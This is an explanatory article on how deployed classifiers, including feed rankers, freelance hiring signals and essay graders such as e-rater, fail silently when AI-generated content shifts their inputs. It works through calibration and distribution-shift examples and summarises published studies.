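# How deployed AI classifiers fail unnoticed when AI-generated content changes their inputs

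## What a deployed classifier learns, and how its inputs can change

A classifier is a computer model that sorts inputs into categories or gives each one a score. Email services use classifiers to catch spam, social networks use them to find hate speech and to decide which posts to spread, and some employers use them to rank job applications. Engineers build a classifier from past examples, so it works only as long as new inputs resemble those examples in the ways that matter. When the resemblance ends, more of the classifier's answers are wrong, but it usually keeps producing them, often with high scores, without crashing or reporting an error.

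The spread of AI-generated text, images and music since 2022 has made changing inputs a practical problem for anyone who runs a classifier on material from the public. Engineers and researchers disagree about the remedy. Some would monitor inputs and scores automatically, some would pay people to continually check fresh samples, some would separate AI-generated material from the rest, and some would abandon fixed classifiers. Comparing these remedies requires some understanding of what a classifier learns and what can change afterwards.

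### From labelled examples to a decision

An imaginary professional network wants to show good posts to more people. Its staff collect several thousand past posts, and reviewers label each one with the correct answer, which the classifier should learn to give: "substantial" if the post says something specific and useful, "generic" if it does not. LinkedIn does much the same. According to Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop*, its editors and content managers use detailed definitions to label thousands of posts as generic or original, usually with several people reviewing each post, and the company trains its models on these labels.

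Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The model learns statistical regularities, such as which words, layouts and kinds of author went with the label "substantial", but not the reviewers' reasons for choosing that label. Engineers then test the model on labelled posts that they kept out of training. LinkedIn has a classifier that predicts which posts in its review queue break the rules. Search Engine Journal reports that LinkedIn tested it on an "out-of-time" sample, meaning posts from a different period than the training data. This is a sensible precaution, but it can only cover changes that have already happened.

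Once the network deploys its classifier, every new post gets a score between 0 and 1, which people often read as the probability that the post is substantial. The network picks a threshold, say 0.7, and other software puts posts that score above it into strangers' feeds and keeps posts that score below it mostly among the author's contacts. Meta (2022) describes the same arrangement on Facebook and Instagram, where a model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate enforcement system decides whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a human reviewer.

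Operators change a classifier's threshold for their own reasons, and doing so doesn't change what the classifier has learned. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would tune its filters to "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). With a higher threshold for removal, the filters take down fewer good posts but leave more bad ones up.

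A threshold makes sense only if a score of 0.7 keeps meaning the same thing. This requires calibration, which is the agreement between scores and outcomes. About 80% of the posts scored 0.8, for example, should turn out to be substantial. In the following invented figures for the network, reviewers checked 1,000 posts at each of three scores, once at launch and again a year later.

| Score | Substantial at launch | Substantial a year later |
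|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 204 of 1,000 (20%) | 190 of 1,000 (19%) |
| 0.5 | 497 of 1,000 (50%) | 380 of 1,000 (38%) |
| 0.8 | 803 of 1,000 (80%) | 520 of 1,000 (52%) |

At launch the classifier is well calibrated. A year later the average score in the sample is still 0.5, but only 36% of the posts are substantial. The network promotes every post scored 0.8, and nearly half of those are now generic. Somebody had to read the posts to get the figures in the right-hand column.

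Calibration needs maintenance even without AI-generated content. Instagram Engineering's *Five things I learned about working on content quality at Instagram* warns against thresholds on raw scores, because scores there could jump from one day to the next when something upstream of the model changed. The team moved to percentiles (acting on the top few per cent of posts, whatever their scores) and recommended daily recalibration as the alternative. Percentiles keep the volume of filtered posts steady but don't ensure that the filter catches the right ones.

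### Three ways for the data to change

Write X for the input, here a post, and Y for its label. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every combination of post and label, and it factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

P(X) is the mix of posts, and P(Y) is the share of each label. P(X | Y) describes what posts with a given label look like. The classifier estimates P(Y | X), the chance that a given post deserves a given label. The label is uncertain because careful reviewers can disagree about the same post. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) includes this disagreement in its theory and criticizes earlier work for assuming that each input has one fixed label.

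A distribution shift is any difference in the joint distribution of inputs and labels between the training data and the data the classifier now receives. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper about software that models what students know, sorts shifts by which factor of the joint distribution changes.

Covariate shift means that P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. Suppose a hundred thousand nurses join the network and the feed fills with posts about ward staffing, but any given post about staffing is as likely to be substantial as before. A classifier that had learned P(Y | X) perfectly would still give the right probabilities. Real classifiers learn it well only for the kinds of input they saw often in training, so errors rise if the training data included few posts like the nurses'. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a more extreme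 example, in which a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs has to classify cartoons of them.

Label shift means that P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. Suppose the network starts paying people to post, and they respond with more generic posts that look just like the old ones. The larger share of generic posts is enough to make the classifier's scores too high. Say half of the training posts were substantial and a post scores 0.8, which is odds of 4:1. If the substantial share then falls to 20%, the prior odds drop from 1:1 to 1:4. By Bayes' rule, the odds for this post fall by the same factor, to 1:1, so its true chance of being substantial is now 50%. An operator who knew the new share could correct every score this way.

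Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the input. A post explaining how to write instructions for a chatbot was useful in early 2023, but the same text is generic today because thousands of other posts have made the same points. A change in the rules can also cause concept drift, and Meta says that its policies evolve with its products, social norms and language. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* calls concept drift perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, since P(Y | X) is what the model is trained to estimate. It can also be the hardest to detect. In its strict form, P(X) does not change, and *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that the data before and after can then look identical to anyone who ignores the labels.

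In practice the shifts overlap, and authors use the terms differently. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) prefers broad definitions so that one episode can count under several headings. For AI-generated posts, the right heading depends on how X is defined. If X is the full text and the reviewers' standards don't change, a flood of polished filler is covariate shift, because the mix of texts changes but each text gets the label it would always have had. But a classifier may in effect respond to much less than the full text, such as vocabulary, sentence length and layout. If X is only those features, the same flood is concept drift, because posts with that profile used to be mostly substantial and now mostly are not.

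### What the operator sees, and how late

Many shifts do no harm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that a good warning system should ignore benign shifts and raise an alarm only when performance drops significantly. A shift is harmful, then, if it pushes the classifier's error rate above what its operator accepts, but the operator does not normally see that rate.

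The dashboard doesn't show an engineer at the network what share of today's posts the classifier gets wrong. It shows statistics about the inputs, such as the number of posts, their length and their language, as well as the average score and the share of posts above the threshold. It also shows complaints from users and some labels for older posts. LinkedIn added a "Seems like AI slop" button for such complaints at the end of July 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

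The engineer also can't tell from the other numbers how well the classifier is working. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that detecting a shift in the inputs does not show how it affects the model. Average scores can stay the same while calibration gets much worse, as in the table above. Complaints come from an unrepresentative group, because a reader who scrolls past an empty post doesn't file one. Participants in workshops at the US standards institute NIST said that people tend to ignore automated requests for feedback, or answer only when they are unhappy, according to Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*.

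Labels would show whether the classifier is still accurate, if they arrived in time. *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) describes a setting where the inputs from time n are available at time n, but their labels arrive only at time n + l, and the lag l may vary at random. A bank eventually learns which card payments were fraudulent, because customers dispute them. No similar event reveals whether a post was substantial, so somebody has to read it. If reviewers read only posts that users report or the classifier scores low, a generic post that scored 0.9 and that nobody reported will never get a label.

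An operator can monitor a classifier more closely by paying for current labels, which are needed to measure precision (the share of flagged posts that are bad) and recall (the share of bad posts that the model flags). Instagram's team recommended computing both every day, partly to notice when a model was decaying.

The detection gap is the time between the start of a harmful shift and when the operator learns of it. If the network's error rate rises above the acceptable level on 1 March and the operator discovers this in a quarterly review on 10 June, the gap is 101 days, and every promotion and demotion in that time came from a classifier that the operator would not knowingly have left running.

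Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, give a formal version of the alarm. Let R₀ be the error rate under normal conditions, ε the increase that the operator tolerates, and R̄ₜ the average error rate from the start of monitoring up to time t. The monitor should raise an alarm when

R̄ₜ > R₀ + ε

The choice of average affects how soon a rise in errors is detected. Suppose R₀ is 10%, ε is 5 points, and after forty normal weeks the error rate jumps to 20%. Even if every week's errors are known exactly, the running average does not pass 15% for another forty weeks. An average over a shorter window would pass it sooner, but would give noisier estimates and more false alarms.

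In practice, monitors estimate the error rate from samples, so small increases take disproportionately long to distinguish from chance. In a simulation in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the average detection delay grew with the inverse square of the change, so an increase half as large took about four times as long to detect. Any lag in the labels adds to this delay.

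### Epistemic failure

"Epistemic failure" here means that the grounds for a system's answers no longer hold, and neither the system nor its operator detects this. Google's flu model is an early example. In 2008, Google researchers noticed that searches for flu tracked the illness in a region, and they built a model that predicted outbreaks. By 2013 it was overestimating flu by a factor of two, and Google quietly dropped it in 2015. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, attributes the error to changes in how people searched, some of them caused by Google's own product changes, but notes that Google released few details and that the exact causes remain unknown. Writing during the COVID-19 pandemic, CSET concluded that in several such cases a reliable signal had become unreliable, and that machine-learning systems are bad at detecting this kind of change.

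An epistemic failure differs from a software fault in that every component still meets its specification. If a bug delivered every post to the network's classifier with the author's history left blank, the scores would go wrong because a component had stopped doing what its engineers specified, and repairing that component would fix them. The two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart on a dashboard because, as Leest and colleagues observe, the same shift in the data can come from a changed population or from a broken pipeline. A classifier in epistemic failure passes what Rao and colleagues call operational monitoring, which checks that the infrastructure delivers consistent service. They separate this from functionality monitoring, which checks that the system still works as intended.

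A deliberate attack on one input is a different case. A scammer might reword a single post until its score rises above 0.7, but the regularities that the classifier learned still hold for everyone else's posts. The distinction is less clear when thousands of people use the same writing tools to score well in the same ranking system. Few of them mean to attack anything, but together they change what a typical high-scoring post is like.

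AI-generated content is an unusual shift because it is fast and large, and because it imitates the traits that classifiers were trained to score highly. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used an AI-content detector, itself a classifier, and found signs of AI authorship on about 1% of sampled .com pages in 2022 and more than 9% in early 2026. Language models learn to reproduce the patterns of human writing, so a polished but empty post can closely resemble the posts that a quality classifier learned to rate as good. Such a post is harder to spot than a cartoon cat in a set of photographs, which looks different from the rest.

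## How a classifier reasons correctly from premises that are no longer true

A classifier's answer works like the conclusion of a short argument: this post is polished, polished posts on this network are usually useful, so this post is probably useful. Logicians call an argument valid when its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound when the premises are also true. If polished posts stop being useful, the argument is still valid but no longer sound, and its conclusion is wrong more often. Engineers can't reread the premise about polished posts and notice that it is out of date, because it exists only as numbers set during the model's training.

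### A worked example

Suppose the imaginary network's classifier responds only to polish, meaning good grammar, tidy layout and a confident tone. At launch 40% of posts are useful, in the sense that a careful reviewer would label them substantial. Of the useful posts 80% are polished, since people with something to say often take trouble over how they say it. Of the useless posts only 20% are. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a polished post is useful:

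P(useful | polished) = (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.32 / 0.44 = 0.73

For an unpolished post, the same rule gives 0.08 / 0.56 = 0.14. The classifier learns both numbers from labelled posts, and at launch its scores are perfectly calibrated.

Then most members start using AI writing tools. Posting becomes so easy that the share of useful posts falls to 20%, and 90% of posts are polished whether they are useful or not.

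| Per 1,000 posts | Useful | Useless | True share useful | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished, at launch | 320 | 120 | 73% | 0.73 |
| Unpolished, at launch | 80 | 480 | 14% | 0.14 |
| Polished, later | 180 | 720 | 20% | 0.73 |
| Unpolished, later | 20 | 80 | 20% | 0.14 |

At launch, polish multiplied the odds that a post was useful by four (0.8 ÷ 0.2). Polish now multiplies those odds by one (0.9 ÷ 0.9), so a polished post is no more likely to be useful than any other, but the classifier still scores it 0.73.

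This looks like success on the network's dashboard. The average score rises from 0.40 to 0.67 (0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.14), while the true share of useful posts halves. With the threshold at 0.7, the network promotes 90% of all posts instead of 44%, and 90% of useful posts instead of 80%. But only 20% of the promoted posts are useful, down from 73%. The accuracy of the rule "polished means useful" falls from 80% (320 + 480 right answers per 1,000 posts) to 26% (180 + 80).

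An engineer who noticed that posts had become more polished still wouldn't know whether they had become more useful. The dashboard would look the same if members had become better writers and polish still predicted usefulness, in which case 67% of posts would now be useful. Estimating accuracy from the classifier's scores would also mislead the engineer, because a calibrated classifier would be correct on 73% of polished posts and 86% of unpolished ones. That implies an overall accuracy of 74%, nearly three times the real figure.

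The correction for label shift is also not enough, because useless posts no longer look as they did at launch. It would lower a polished post's score to 0.50, but the true chance is 0.20.

Retraining the classifier on newly labeled current posts would correct its scores, but polish still wouldn't help it tell useful posts from useless ones. It would score every post 0.20, because a fifth of them are useful. The network could get back to 80% accuracy by treating every post as useless, but it would then miss all the useful ones. To find those, the classifier would need another trait, one that writing tools have not made common.

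Real classifiers use many traits at once, and few links break as completely as this one. Some of the best data on how far such links have weakened come from scientific publishing and freelance work.

### Complex prose in scientific papers

Complex, polished prose used to be a rough sign of careful research. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang et al., 2025) tested whether it still is, using 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities).

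To find papers written with AI help, the researchers took abstracts from before 2023 as a sample of human writing, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite them, and recorded how often each word appeared in the two versions. They then counted a later abstract as AI-assisted if its vocabulary was similar enough to that of the rewritten versions.

The researchers measured complexity by sentence length and syllables per word, using an inverted Flesch reading-ease score. As a proxy for quality, they used whether a preprint from 2023 or later had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Among papers without signs of AI help, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published, in all three repositories. AI-assisted papers were more complex on average, but among them, those with more complex writing were less likely to be published. The same reversal appeared for syllables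 per word alone, participle clauses and promotional language, and it remained after the researchers controlled for field and month.

Publication depends on much besides quality, so the researchers repeated the test on the 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference that releases referees' reports even for papers it rejects. They had about 28,000 reports, and the referees' scores showed the same reversal.

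A reversal harms a fixed classifier more than the change in the worked example, where polish only stopped carrying information. A classifier that still rewarded complexity would tend to rank weaker AI-assisted papers above stronger ones. It would also receive more AI-assisted papers. After authors started using AI, they posted between 36% (arXiv) and 60% (SSRN) more preprints than similar authors who had not. Jones (2026) reports in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?* that arXiv recently decided to cap how many papers one person can submit.

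The study does not establish that AI use caused the reversal. Authors chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have differed in other ways. The detector checks only abstracts and almost certainly misses AI text that authors edited heavily. The AI-assisted group may therefore overrepresent authors who pasted in a draft with little editing, which would make AI-assisted work look weaker than it is. Referees who recognized and disliked AI prose could also have produced the reversal, even if the underlying research was no worse.

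The data also end before reasoning models arrived, and AI use has spread a great deal since. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Kobak, 2026) estimates from word frequencies in full texts that 89% of open-access biomedical papers showed an excess of AI-associated vocabulary by the end of 2025. When nearly everyone uses the tools, AI-assisted papers are no longer a distinct group, and readers may now learn little about any paper from its complexity. Kusumegi and colleagues accept that newer models could amplify, alter or even reverse what they found.

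### Tailored applications on Freelancer.com

Freelancer.com, a site where employers hire remote workers for short jobs, records how well the work turns out. Applicants name a price and write a short proposal. According to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, so they need a quick way to choose. Before AI, one way was to look for applicants who had clearly read the job post.

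In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. To measure how well proposals were tailored to the job, they had a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, answer nine questions about each proposal it graded. Five questions, which counted double, were about the particular job, such as whether the applicant understood its goal. The other four were about general qualities, such as clear English. Proposals that nearly copied the same worker's other proposals got no credit on the first five. The scale ran from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

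Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved an applicant's chances of being hired for a job with a budget of $30 to $250 as much as cutting the price by $25.67. After March 2024, the equivalent price cut was $14.85. Tailoring scores had also become more spread out by then, so a standard deviation covered more points, and the effect on hiring per point fell by almost two-thirds.

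Before ChatGPT, employers had good reason to pay for tailoring because it took time, and applicants who spent more time on a proposal were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Each extra point of tailoring was associated with a rise of about 1.7 percentage points in a hired worker's chance of five-star completion, but in the later period the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The later estimate comes from only 1,659 hires, but it is precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the earlier one.

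In April 2023, the site introduced its own AI writing tool, which produced a tailored proposal at one click. Proposals from this tool scored 11.88 on average, compared with 5.16 for proposals written before ChatGPT. Among the tool's proposals, those that workers spent longer on scored lower.

Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect on hiring by building an economic model of the market before ChatGPT and removing the written proposals from it, which left employers with prices, reputations and other visible facts about the applicants. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers as a group were about as well off as before, because lower wages made up for less able workers. The simulation is an extreme case, since real employers in 2024 still gave tailoring some weight.

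Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site from January to September 2023, using 5.8 million applications for web-programming and internet-marketing jobs. They measured tailoring by the overlap in keywords between a proposal and the job post, giving more weight to rarer words. Only workers on certain membership plans could use the AI tool, so the researchers could compare workers with and without access. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations, and workers who had written generic proposals gained most from access. Workers submitted over 75% of the AI-written proposals within a minute of clicking the tool's button.

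After the tool's launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private chats that employers start with applicants) weakened by 52%. It weakened by 70% for proposals that workers wrote with the tool and by 36% for the rest, some of which may have come from ChatGPT. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, and they seem to have discounted tailoring in general. The change came within the first month. Employers who had hired on the site before cut the weight they gave to tailoring by about half, and newcomers cut it by just over a quarter. Meanwhile, the link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score strengthened by 22%.

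Both studies found that tailoring lost much of its value, and because they measured it so differently, the result is unlikely to be an artefact of either method. They give different impressions of the harm. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs that employers filled or workers completed, and suggest that reputation partly replaced the proposals. Galdin and Silbert's estimates imply that reputation would be a poor replacement, because visible characteristics, including reputation, explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. Yet in their own data, the hiring rate after ChatGPT was 97% of its earlier level and the job completion rate was 99%. Completion is a crude measure, since a mediocre website can count as complete. Still, the evidence that worse workers now get the jobs comes mainly from a simulation, and is much weaker than the evidence that tailoring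 lost much of its value.

Two field experiments in *Labor market signals* (2026) support the same conclusion. Language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but brought no more interview invitations, because the improvements were mostly in standardized passages that recruiters gave little weight. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves.

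### From human judges to classifiers

People made the decisions in all of these studies, but part of the evidence also applies to classifiers. If tailoring no longer predicts good work, it is no more useful to a model than to an employer. Galdin and Silbert decided against measuring proposals with a model trained on successful applications from before ChatGPT, because the features that predicted success in that period depended on how the market worked then.

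The employers began to discount tailoring within weeks, but a fixed classifier's weights stay the same until engineers change them. A classifier trained on hires from 2021 and 2022 would have learned that proposals at the top of the tailoring scale won jobs nearly four times as often as the average proposal. It would then have given many AI-written proposals high scores because they fall in that part of the scale. The evidence from employers therefore probably understates how far an unmodified classifier would go wrong.

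A classifier fails this way only if it uses a trait that AI-generated content has changed. Freelancer.com's own ranking algorithm orders applications mostly by reputation and past performance and ignores the text of the proposals, so tailored letters can't distort its rankings. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) shows the same contrast between classifiers that detect automated social media accounts. The researchers replaced the measurements of each account's text with values typical of human accounts. A classifier that relied on the text then did worse than chance, while one that relied on the account's behaviour did as well as before. They meant this as a worst case, and rewording the posts hurt performance much less.

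Some automated judges may depend on surface traits more than people do. *Style over Substance?* (2026) cites a finding by Kousha and Thelwall that, in many fields, ChatGPT's ratings of research follow linguistic complexity and length more closely than experts' ratings do. If so, anyone who replaced expert reviewers with ChatGPT would rely more on complexity just as it was becoming less useful.

### Where an outdated premise can sit

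In the worked example, the outdated premise was in the classifier's weights, the numbers set during training. Google's flu model, described in Carnegie Mellon statistics notes as an outstanding example of concept drift, failed in the same way. Engineers can update weights by retraining on current labels, but a deployed system also depends on other premises, and retraining may not update those.

The threshold is one such premise. The imaginary network chose 0.7 when posts above that score were useful 73% of the time. If its engineers retrain the classifier but forget to update the threshold, every post scores 0.20 and the network promotes nothing. They could instead set the threshold to limit one kind of error, for example so that the network promotes at most 20% of useless posts. The Carnegie Mellon University notes recommend this kind of rule as more robust than minimizing mistakes. The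 rule still works when the share of useful posts changes, because the limit applies only to useless posts, but it fails when useless posts start to look different. In the example, the share of useless posts that the network promotes rises from 20% to 90% while the threshold stays the same.

The written policy that reviewers use to judge whether a post is useful can also go out of date. Suppose the network's guidelines favor posts with concrete figures, and writing tools then start adding plausible figures to everything. Reviewers who follow the guidelines will still treat figures as a sign of usefulness, and retraining on their new labels will carry that mistake into the classifier. If the network does rewrite its guidelines, the classifier will go on applying the old ones until reviewers relabel posts and engineers retrain it. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes an alternative in which a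 platform puts the policy text into a language model's instructions, so that an edit takes effect without retraining. This removes the delay, but somebody still has to notice that the policy needs editing, and the language model's own knowledge may be out of date.

A classifier may also take another model's output as an input. For instance, the network might lower the score of any post that an AI-content detector flags. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) tested detectors on abstracts of scientific papers and found that human writing had drifted. One detector marked 2.3% of sentences from 2010 abstracts and 15.1% of sentences from 2020 abstracts as AI-generated, though people had written all of them. A network that used this detector would penalize members for writing in a more recent style. Its engineers could examine the quality classifier's own weights without finding the cause, especially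 if another company supplied the detector.

### When the standard itself moves

A careful reviewer would have given polished filler the same label before AI as today. But Yee (2025) argues in *The limits of machine learning models of misinformation* that when classifying misinformation, the right label for the same text can change.

He argues that people call a statement misinformation when it seems to break their community's conventions about information, usually conventions about what is true or misleading. Classifiers can learn these judgements only while the conventions are reasonably settled, and historical and empirical studies suggest that the conventions often settle only for a while. A high score on test data therefore shows that a classifier matched the standards of the period when people labelled the data. Suppose health authorities reject a claim about a new disease in March and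 accept it in September. A classifier trained in March would still flag the claim in September, correctly applying March's standard.

Yee considers three remedies. He finds larger fixed training sets inadequate, because a classifier can't learn new judgements from more examples of old ones. He rejects social engineering as unethical. He prefers dynamic sampling, in which the training data are updated as standards change, but expects it to have only limited success, because the values behind the judgements are hard to encode in a form that changes as they do. He concludes that such classifiers are at most a kind of recommender system, not detectors of truth. On this view, a high misinformation score is closer to a prediction that a community would object to a statement than to a finding that the statement is false.

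The argument is philosophical, and it is stronger for labels that depend on a community's judgement, which may change, than for labels that record a fact. Whether a headline is misleading is the first kind, and whether a quotation was invented is the second. Misinformation classifiers can also fail simply because new rumours appear, even if everyone's standards stay fixed. *Yesterday's News*, which introduces a test set for such classifiers, notes that misinformation changes much faster than moderators can label it, and that current detectors cannot cope with material unlike their training data.

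An operator can tell which problem it has by giving current reviewers a batch of old items without showing them the old labels. If the new labels differ from the old ones by more than reviewers normally disagree, the old labels train the classifier to apply a standard that people no longer hold. If the labels match but the classifier does badly on recent items, its training examples are still labeled correctly but no longer cover what people post.

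## Why fluent but empty content gets high scores

In the last worked example, no post could score above 0.73 because the classifier detected only whether a post was polished, and in the past, 73% of polished posts were useful. Because of how it computes scores, a classifier that measures polish on a scale can give a post 0.99 even if nobody has ever labelled one like it.

### What the score measures

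A simple classifier multiplies each trait of the input by a weight, adds up the results to get a total z, and converts z into a score with the sigmoid function:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a total of 2.2 gives 0.90, and a total of 4.6 gives 0.99. Inputs with a total of 0 form the decision boundary, and an input's distance from that boundary is proportional to the absolute value of its total. The score therefore measures distance from the boundary, and the formula doesn't account for whether the training data included similar inputs.

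Suppose the imaginary network's classifier uses two traits, polish and specific detail. It measures both in standard deviations from the average training post, and training has produced the rule z = 1.5 × polish + 1 × detail.

| Post | Polish | Detail | z | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical good post | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| Typical poor post | −1 | −1 | −2.5 | 0.08 |
| Flawless filler | 4 | −1 | 5 | 0.99 |

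In the training posts, more polished writing was usually also more detailed. Almost none of the posts resembled the filler in the last row, so the labels contain almost no evidence about such posts. The classifier still scores the filler above the good post because the filler is twice as far from the boundary. Polish is a shortcut feature here, meaning a surface trait that correlated with the right label in training but isn't what the label means.

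Classifiers with several categories usually replace the sigmoid with the softmax function, which turns one output per category into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … )

The probabilities depend only on the differences between the model's outputs. With two categories, outputs of 10 and 5 give the leading category a probability of 0.993. Outputs of −5 and −10 give the same probability, even though they indicate little sign of either category. Unless engineers add a "none of these" category, the model divides all the probability among its existing categories, even for a page of random characters.

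Deep networks learn their own traits from the raw input, but most finish with the same step. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune showed the consequence in *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (2015). They started from random images, mutated them, and kept the ones an image classifier scored highest. After many rounds they had patterns of static and stripes that no person would recognize as anything, yet the classifier identified some as familiar animals or objects with more than 99% confidence. Because the researchers searched for these images, the experiment shows that such inputs exist but not how often they occur by accident.

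Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that, under a mild condition on the weights, multiplying almost any input x by a large enough number α brings a ReLU network's softmax confidence arbitrarily close to 1, however little the scaled input resembles the training data. ReLUs are common components that pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A network built from them divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its outputs are a linear function of the input. As α grows, αx eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the two highest outputs grows in proportion to α, so the confidence approaches 1.

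Real inputs have limits, such as the maximum brightness of a pixel, so the proof doesn't imply that any particular post will score 0.99. It does show that a network of this design can't be relied on to give less confident scores for unfamiliar inputs. Unlike static, AI-written filler has familiar traits, and only their combination is new, with the fluency of the best training posts and the content of the worst.

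### Essay graders, from nonsense to AI

Automated essay graders have had this problem for more than twenty years. In 2002, Powers and colleagues showed that essays with little content could get high scores if they had the right formal features, according to *Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing* (2026).

One of the best-studied graders is e-rater, which the testing organization ETS uses to produce one of the two scores on essays in the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an admissions test for graduate schools. *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2024) lists seven of its features. Four count errors of grammar, usage, mechanics and style. "Organization" is the logarithm of the number of discourse units, the segments into which e-rater divides an essay, and "development" is the logarithm of their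 average length. "Word complexity" is average word length. None of the seven depends on whether a claim is true or an argument makes sense, though all of them can correlate with essay quality when students write the essays.

In 2014 Les Perelman, a critic of automated grading, and three undergraduates built a program to exploit this. Their BABEL generator ("Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language") produces grammatical nonsense with long, rare words. One essay included the claim that "knowledge is vehemently and boisterously contemporary". Perelman writes that they based the design largely on the published description of e-rater's features.

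They submitted the essays to a practice website where e-rater marked them out of 6. According to Perelman's *BABEL Generator*, 16 of the 38 scored essays got a 6, 18 got a 5 and four got a 4. The four that got a 4 were also the shortest, at 481 to 536 words, while every essay that got a 6 had at least 896 words. A 39th essay, at 1,071 words, was too long for e-rater to score.

*Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018) describes a filter for these essays, but warns that they are just one type of gaming. A filter for nonsense can't catch many essays by modern language models, because their sentences make sense.

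Zhong and colleagues, most of them at ETS, tested e-rater on such essays. They had ten language models write 200 essays each on two GRE questions. Professional GRE raters scored the essays on the same scale as e-rater, without knowing that AI had written any of them. These are the average scores for four of the models.

| Model | Human raters | e-rater | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 |
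| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.79 |
| Llama 1 (13B) | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 |

E-rater scored all ten models' essays higher than people did, and the gap was by far the largest for the original Llama, which wrote the worst essays. Human raters gave 78% of its essays a 2 or less, while e-rater gave 79% of them a 4 or more. Zhong and colleagues note that e-rater agrees well with human raters on essays written by people, and conclude that its features are inadequate for scoring essays with nearly perfect language but shallow meaning. E-rater also gave the BABEL essays an average of 5.32, the same as GPT-4o's, although they answered different questions and were mostly much longer.

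The study covers two questions and models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models write better essays, which should narrow the gap if their content has improved as much as their style. But the gap came from e-rater's features, which better writing doesn't change.

Many newer graders are language models, and the evidence on how they treat AI-written essays is thinner. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites 2024 research in which GPT-4 gave higher scores to more predictable texts, and 2025 research in which language-model graders tended to rate GPT's essays above human ones. *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025) cites a similar result for graders built on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports an Estonian experiment in which GPT-4.1 wrote 20 school-leaving essays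 and a language-model grader gave 19 of them the maximum of 27 points. The same grader gave student essays an average of 18.2, compared with 13.95 from two human graders. This is weak evidence of over-scoring, because GPT-4.1's instructions included guidance based on the marking scheme, and its essays may have been good.

The same preference can hurt people whose writing is unpolished. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two language models consistently marked essays down for informal or non-native phrasing. The bias was severe for essays, where a grader has to judge the whole argument. In mathematics, where wording doesn't affect whether an answer is right, the models gave nearly everything close to full marks.

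Fluency can also raise scores when people do the marking. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three students of Korean language and literature used a 100-point scheme to score six school pupils' essays and 24 by language models. The models' essays averaged 71.8 and the pupils' 53.4. Spelling and register (how well the level of formality fits the genre) accounted for 45% of the difference. Every reader gave every AI essay full marks for spelling. The pupils scored higher on creative content and natural phrasing, but agreement among the readers was low on both.

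This is a good illustration of how labels come to reward fluency, although the sample is tiny and the marking scheme, which gives half its points to expression, has not been validated. Spelling is easier to mark consistently than creativity, so a classifier trained on these totals would get a clear signal about spelling and mostly noise about creativity.

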